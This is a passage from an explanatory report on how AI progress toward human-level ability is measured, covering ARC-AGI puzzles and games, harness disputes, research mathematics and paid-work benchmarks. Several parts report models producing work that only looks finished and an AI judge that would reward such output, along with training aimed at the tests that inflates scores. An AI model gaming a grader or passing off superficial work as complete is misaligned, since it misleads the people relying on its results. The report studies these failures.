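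The projected dates are also relevant to the level claim. If they are right, AI will go from matching skilled generalists to outperforming committees of experts at agentic work in less than a year, and from matching average people to outperforming top performers at puzzles in about two years. Chess programs took about two decades to go from the level of an average player to better than anyone. However, the projections extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and there are several reasons to distrust the human levels they use.

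One is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. With so few scores, many different sets of abilities fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculations arrived at different answers. To get the runs to agree on what the four abilities were, the analysts had to add two assumptions:

- Experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The analysis treats such rankings as certain.
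- Each new model in a family, such as successive versions of Claude Opus, is probably better than the last, and more so if more time has passed. The data can overrule this one.

Both assumptions seem reasonable, and they improved the predictions of scores that the analysts had held back. But the estimates rely heavily on the first, because the human data include no experts or top performers on any of the three benchmarks that best define fluid intelligence. The experts' level on puzzles therefore comes from assuming they are at least as good as generalists, and from their results on other tests. For agentic capabilities, none of the three main benchmarks has a human score. The 80% listed for committees of experts on legal and financial work is actually the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

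Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The table shows the placement from the six. In the other four, the human groups are lower on agentic capabilities and higher on fluid intelligence, so AI is about to overtake every human group at agentic work but is still worse than the average person at puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The split does not mean that the majority placement has a 60% chance of being right, because how many runs reach each answer can depend on their starting points.

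The earliest date in the table is spring 2027, so nobody can check the projections directly yet. Results for newer models will be of limited help. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would raise a model's estimated fluid intelligence, but it wouldn't show how far ahead of experts the model was until some experts had taken the same test. The analysts say better human data would do the most to narrow the date ranges, which at 95% confidence extend over several more years, and much further for agentic work.

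### DeepMind's plan for testing people and AI together

Google DeepMind has proposed collecting such data systematically. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing tests, including those of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

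Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the AI on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and have outsiders check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the AI outperforms.

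This would test the profile claim much more directly than an AGI score. It would also provide some evidence on the order claim, because an AI could be above the 99th percentile for one faculty and below the median for another. But it couldn't distinguish an AI slightly better than everyone in the sample from one a thousand times better. A sample of ordinary adults would also contain few of the world's best mathematicians.

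So far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of only imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the plan in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly invited outside researchers to help build the tests through a Kaggle competition (*Measuring progress toward AGI*, 2026).

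GPT-5 would be judged quite differently under the two lists of ten. Mathematics is a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, but Burnell and colleagues place mathematical knowledge under memory. They also leave speed out of the ten and recommend measuring it separately for everything. Their approach to memory may matter most, because they want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, and judge how well a system keeps track of information regardless of how it does so. A model that kept good notes on its past conversations might therefore do well on memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues could call the notes a contortion. Burnell and colleagues recognize that a history quiz tests search rather than memory if the system can look up historical events online, so they want people to have the same tools as the AI.

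Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people in the sample. That understates the milestone, because most people are below the median on at least one faculty. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, around the top of the usual range for human tests, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

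### An index of jaggedness

Another group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put a number on unevenness itself. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first express each of a model's scores as a distance from the human average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the average human score, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A $z$ of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. Morris and colleagues then limit every $z$ to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index, $J$, is the standard deviation of a model's own $z$ values across all $N$ tasks:

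$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is their average. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that is equally far below.

The worked example uses two versions of Google's Gemini and two tasks, a mathematics competition for high-school students and the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
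|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 ($z$ = 1.99) | 14.25 ($z$ = 2.29) |
| Puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% ($z$ = −1.02) | 75% ($z$ = 0.47) |
| Average $z$ | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| $J$ | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two $z$ values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is half of 1.99 + 1.02, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little at mathematics and a lot at puzzles, so it is less jagged. If $J$ continued to fall from one generation to the next, that would count against the profile claim.

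Morris and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The comparison also mixes two groups of people, since the mathematics average comes from students who qualified for a difficult competition and the puzzle average comes from ordinary adults. Ordinary adults would do much worse at the mathematics, so measuring both tasks against them would make both models look more jagged.

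People's abilities are uneven too, so a $J$ above 0 doesn't by itself make a model unlike a person. If people's scores on the two tasks were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 15 would have a gap between their scores at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 400 would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Some of the fall in $J$ may also come from the tests' maximum scores. The highest possible $z$ is 2.50 in mathematics, where Gemini 3 Pro was already within a point of full marks, and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both would have a $J$ of 0.47, so models will tend to look smoother as they approach the top of these tests, however far apart their real abilities are.

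Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge that it might be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to remove its own relative weaknesses. They also point out that human-level AI need not be human-like, and that a very jagged system could transform society well before it was competent at everything. Their index can't measure jaggedness among abilities far above human level, because it counts anything more than 3 standard deviations above people as 3. An AI that was 3 standard deviations above people at puzzles and 300 above them at arithmetic would therefore have a $J$ of 0.

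## ARC-AGI: puzzles that people solve easily

The ARC-AGI tests consist of tasks that ordinary adults can do and that AI couldn't do when each version came out. If AI keeps lacking some ability that most adults have while far surpassing them in others, the order claim is true, so it matters how long such gaps last. François Chollet released the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. The tests also largely define the "fluid intelligence" scale on which the August 2026 analysis placed the best models below human experts.

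### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

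By this definition, a high score on a practised task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise the score without making the system more intelligent. They can build their own knowledge into the system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or give it almost unlimited practice, as KataGo's did. Such a system may fail as soon as the task changes.

Chollet therefore wants tests that nobody can practise for and that need only knowledge everyone has. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, so a general AI should be compared with people and start from similar priors. The ARC-AGI tasks are designed for test-takers who can count, recognise symmetry, and understand that objects persist and can be inside one another. They use no language or facts about the world.

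### A puzzle and a game

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells, usually between two and five pairs. In each pair, some unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give an example with shapes that have holes in them, which one could solve like this:

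1. Compare the grids in each pair. Some of the shapes change colour.
2. Look for something that predicts the new colour. The number of holes does.
3. Notice that the grid also contains coloured rectangles with holes, and that they work as a key. If the blue rectangle has one hole and the green one has two, shapes with one hole turn blue and shapes with two turn green.
4. Read the key in the new grid and colour its shapes to match.

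The rectangles are symbols that have meaning only in this puzzle. Chollet and colleagues found that AI systems had great trouble with such symbols in 2025, although most people learn them within a few minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, called environments. The screen has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, and nobody explains the goal or the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

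One game, tu93, is a maze game with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out which object they control, work out where it should go, learn what happens when it meets a guard, and predict the patrols before planning a route. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played it with programming tools, it first wrote a program to find a route through the maze, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 completed all nine levels.

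The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI takes. If $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and $a$ is the AI's number, the AI gets

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1.15. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median player gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15, so an AI that equals the median player on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

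### How well people do

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks in each of the last two versions. For ARC-AGI-2, it paid 407 members of the public to solve puzzles in 90-minute sessions. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people had solved, at least in part, within two attempts. The 100% is therefore a group's combined result. If ten people each tried the same ten puzzles and exactly two people solved each puzzle, all ten would count as "human-solvable" even though the average person scored 20%.

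The average was much better than that. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts a typical person's score at 60%. This fits Chollet and colleagues' paper, in which people solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted and 66% of those kept in the test. People's scores had no clear relationship with their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background.

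For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 486 people at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, with a 30-minute limit, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, in which people completed every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The foundation says that the private games used for official scores are harder still.

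A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above what an average person would get, because the number of actions to match comes only from people who completed the level. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the foundation never reports an average human score and estimates from its graphs that the average would be between 40% and 80%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that people reliably score above 90%, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of games people left unfinished.

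### From near zero to near full marks

ARC-AGI-1 went largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% when it used far more computing power. By autumn 2026 several models had scored 98.5%.

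The later versions fell faster:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
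| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. o3 scored below that, so it had essentially failed the test. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored far above the average person.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores may exaggerate how sudden the progress was. momom2 objects that squaring the ratio of human to AI actions and giving most weight to the hardest levels makes the score close to pass or fail. An AI that cuts its actions from five times the human number to the human number has improved fivefold, but its score rises from 4% to 100%. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, so the rise in scores mostly reflects how many games the models can work out.

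### The harness dispute

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its past work and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, it carries forward only what the model wrote in its visible reply and discards the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

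OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup, while ARC Prize wanted one standard setup so that companies could be compared. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, another dispute was over whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, even the scores of 7.8% and 30.2% in the table may not be fully comparable.

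ARC Prize had a good reason to be suspicious of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some for three of the games and then tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The harness's builders had put their own understanding of certain games into it. This objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so discarding a model's seems a strange way to make the comparison with them fair.

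Astra's results at different settings suggest that its memory was the main problem. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even when told not to reason privately. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and 17.5% with a little. It may have scored higher with none because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its working into the reply, which the harness keeps.

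The 62.7% is comparable with the other ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do as people use it.

Later models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize now runs models with both harnesses, so these figures don't show a jump from 62.7%.

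### Whether Astra is AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. By this definition, Astra's efficiency may matter more than its score. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could complete the games.

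It nevertheless says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that full marks wouldn't prove AGI had arrived. This position is consistent, but the public may have got a different impression. When the test came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

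Chollet's own definition gives a stronger reason for caution, because it requires a test to control for prior knowledge and experience. Counting actions controls only for experience within the game, not for what Astra learned in training, which could include many similar games. People also bring experience, in some cases from years of playing video games, but nobody had prepared them for this test.

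The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra therefore still cost much more per game than a human tester, though the cost of such results has tended to fall quickly.

### What closed the gaps

People who think jaggedness is temporary can point out that AI has caught up faster on each new version of the test. It took about five years to match people on ARC-AGI-1, well under a year and a half to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months to do the same on ARC-AGI-3, at least with the Provider Adapter. In July 2026, Alberto extended the trend and predicted that the third test would be finished by the end of the year. If every gap that researchers find closes this quickly, weaknesses won't keep AI below the human level for long.

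Each time AI caught up, the foundation looked for and found new tasks that people could do and AI couldn't. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch therefore shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common, which weakens the case for expecting more gaps based on this history.

There are signs that puzzles people solve easily but AI struggles with are getting harder to find. People took about 30 seconds over a typical puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 minutes in ARC-AGI-2, and the median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes. Success rates have also dropped, from 97% or 98% for the two people who first tried the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 to 66% for ARC-AGI-2 and 42% for completing a public game in ARC-AGI-3. These numbers measure slightly different things, and games naturally take longer than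 puzzles, but the tasks described as "easy for humans" are much harder than they were in 2019. ARC Prize is considering future tests of open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, neither of which most people would find easy.

### Targeted training

It is also possible that developers closed the gaps by training for the tests, without giving their models a general ability to learn. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this could work even though the official puzzles are secret. A developer asks a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After this has been repeated over millions of puzzles, a secret puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised.

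The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour, but the model used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning.

Training for the puzzles can produce high scores. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that learned only from ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip, and can't do anything but solve these puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same share as the o3 preview solved on a different set, but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

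Cost is only a limited help in telling the explanations apart. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), o3's preview needed about $200 per puzzle to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1, while Gemini 3 Pro did it a year later for 49 cents. A very high cost suggests that a system is searching laboriously and hasn't learned efficiently. But a low cost could mean either that the model reasons better or that it has practised so many similar puzzles that it hardly needs to reason.

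Results on unfamiliar tasks are more informative, and so far they are mixed. In ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Both models do much better than the average person on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but score very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their high puzzle scores evidently don't come from a general ability to learn new things, although the games also require memory and planning that smaller models may lack.

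The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes narrow training less effective.

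Both could be true, since training on a wide enough variety of games might teach a model to explore and plan in games generally. But that training might not help it learn an unfamiliar job. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. ARC puzzles and games meet the second condition, but many jobs don't. This is close to what Epoch AI calls the contingent world, in which gaps close where somebody pays for the right training. A model could also get a perfect score without improving all round. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found GPT-6.2 more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

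Launch-day scores on the next ARC test won't settle this. If the foundation again selects tasks that current models fail, those models will score badly however well they can learn. A more revealing test would be to design new games without trying them on any model, then give them to people and the best models before developers can train models on them.

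## Research mathematics and ordinary paid work

The ARC Prize Foundation selects tasks that AI fails, so its puzzles can't show how much AI's weaknesses matter elsewhere. Mathematics and paid work are a better test of the order claim, because both matter outside the laboratory and the same models have attempted both. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. The technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that it scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. The lower score is not as bad as it looks, though, and neither percentage compares Astra with a typical person.

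### What the mathematics results show

The 97.6% score is on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI has since corrected errors in the problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

The mathematicians who wrote these problems knew the answers, so at least one person can solve each of them. But the problems come from many specialised fields, so probably nobody could solve nearly all of them. Astra's score is therefore evidence of superhuman breadth and speed. It doesn't show that Astra is better than the leading specialist in any one field.

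Unsolved problems are a harder test. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had settled ten of them, with proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly, and to judge whether the result matters. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at the time.

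An incorrect claim in October 2025 gave some reason for caution. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. Finding published solutions is useful, but it is another example of breadth.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* raises a different problem, which is that OpenAI admitted to failures on other major problems without disclosing how many. Ten successes in twelve attempts would mean something quite different from ten in a thousand.

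Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test whose results include failures as well as successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists 1,217 Erdős problems, chose 68 unsolved ones that he considered difficult and important. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could consult an offline library of mathematics papers. Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

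Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money. It solved three more problems:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, mostly because of failures. Astra solved problem 74 every time but never solved most of the others, so its ability is very uneven even within this one kind of mathematics.

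Solving two of the 68 problems is arguably more impressive than scoring 97.6%, because a good mathematician given three days for each problem would probably solve none. The test also requires proofs to be written in Lean, which is more than mathematicians usually provide. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its ordinary written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

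Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which had published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model earlier that month. Many manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to work out how many of the 722 are important.

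Other achievements are mostly about speed. Hinchcliffe reports Anthropic's claim that about 1,000 agents running on its model Claude Fable 5.2 translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Nobody could do that so quickly, but the theorem was proved in the 1990s.

AI is now far ahead of any individual at solving a wide range of precisely stated problems, and it has solved a few that no specialist had managed to solve. Solving such problems doesn't test whether it can choose good questions or build new theories, which is a large part of what the best mathematicians do. The evidence that AI is far above people is therefore strong for problem solving but much weaker for mathematics as a profession.

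### Two tests of paid work

GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, compare AI's work with a professional's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how the two benchmarks differ.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had already done for clients |
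| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, animations, floor plans, music |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| AI succeeds if | An expert prefers its work or calls it a tie | Evaluators find its work at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Score of GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

One GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment company. One Remote Labor Index project is to make a 3D model of earbuds from photographs, along with five animations of their features. The same model did as well as a professional on most GDPval tasks but on almost none of the Remote Labor Index projects.

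The grading can't explain this, since both tests count a tie as a success. The greater length of the Remote Labor Index's projects doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models don't do worse on projects that took people longer. Models fail at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, and finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

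The main difference is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are best at. Projects in the Remote Labor Index usually require the AI to see or hear what it has made, and to operate design software. For one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

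Another reason the early scores were low is that the testers gave the models only an hour per project and little of the software the work required. By July 2026 the models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. They may still be at a disadvantage, because some professional software, such as Photoshop, doesn't run on the testers' Linux computers.

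The best score on the index has risen quickly, from 2.5% when it came out in late 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the scores of Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On GDPval, Brand and Burnham give a top score of 74% in February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, which has longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than the previous Astra.

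The Remote Labor Index compares AI with a different professional on each project. Hardly anyone can arrange music, draw floor plans and animate advertisements, so a single freelancer who attempted all 240 projects would probably do much worse than Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%.

Whether this counts as a weakness depends on who AI is compared with. AI still does worse than the relevant specialist on most projects, which is what matters to a client. If matching people in every field means matching the professionals in that field, AI hasn't done it, and the order claim looks right so far, since AI is much further along in mathematics than in design work. The Remote Labor Index is not evidence of a weakness relative to an average adult.

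### Mostly right and reliably right

A model can do most of a job well and still produce nothing usable. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from multi-week projects in which the relevant facts are scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

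Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. A system that does two thirds of each task properly also falls short of what employers generally expect of staff, but it could save people a lot of time as an assistant.

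Consistency is a separate problem. OpenAI says that on a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. Someone who relies on the answers can't easily tell which questions are in the other 37.5%.

METR's time horizon estimates depend heavily on the required reliability. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% chance of success and 27 minutes at 80%.

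If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of success would shrink exponentially with length, and the ratio between the two horizons would be

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon would then be about 93 minutes. The actual estimate is much shorter, which means the model fails a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones. Even among METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, length is only part of what makes a task hard for the model.

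Physical work has long been the standard example of what AI does badly. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels difficult. Language models are now improving at physical tasks too. In RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also released a video of robots under the model's control unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. These are Anthropic's own results,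 and working in a simulation is much easier than working in a kitchen or on a building site.

### The consultants of 2023

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who coined the term "jagged frontier", studied how AI's uneven abilities affect the people who use it. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group to work either with GPT-4 or without AI.

On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. On that problem, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

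GPT-4 was weak by present standards, so the results don't show what AI can do now. The researchers also chose the harder problem because the model failed at it, so we can't infer how common such problems were. But the experiment shows that a model's weakness can lead to errors even when a person is supervising. The consultants were skilled enough to solve the problem, but many apparently trusted the model's plausible wrong answer.

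### Why mathematics came first

One reason is that computers can check mathematics, so developers can train models on the reasoning that led to correct answers, as they can with ARC puzzles. Metz explains that this method, called reinforcement learning, works well for mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, and less well for creative writing or philosophy, where people disagree about what is good.

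The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and found out how hard design work is to check. It adjusted the judge to agree with human evaluators about older models, then tried it on new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 8.33%. To notice a faked bathroom picture, the judge would have needed to open and inspect the 3D file, which it was bad at for the same reasons as the models it was judging. A developer who used the judge to train a model would partly be rewarding work that only looks finished.

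Checking also makes a model more useful after training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If a system makes 100 attempts at a proof and one is correct, the proof checker Lean can identify it, and the 99 failures use up only computing power. Making 100 attempts helps much less when nobody can easily tell a good one from a bad one.

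In many jobs, by contrast, everything has to go right. If a project has 100 steps that depend on one another and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole project only 37% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed projects, which may be part of why scores on the Remote Labor Index rose so fast.

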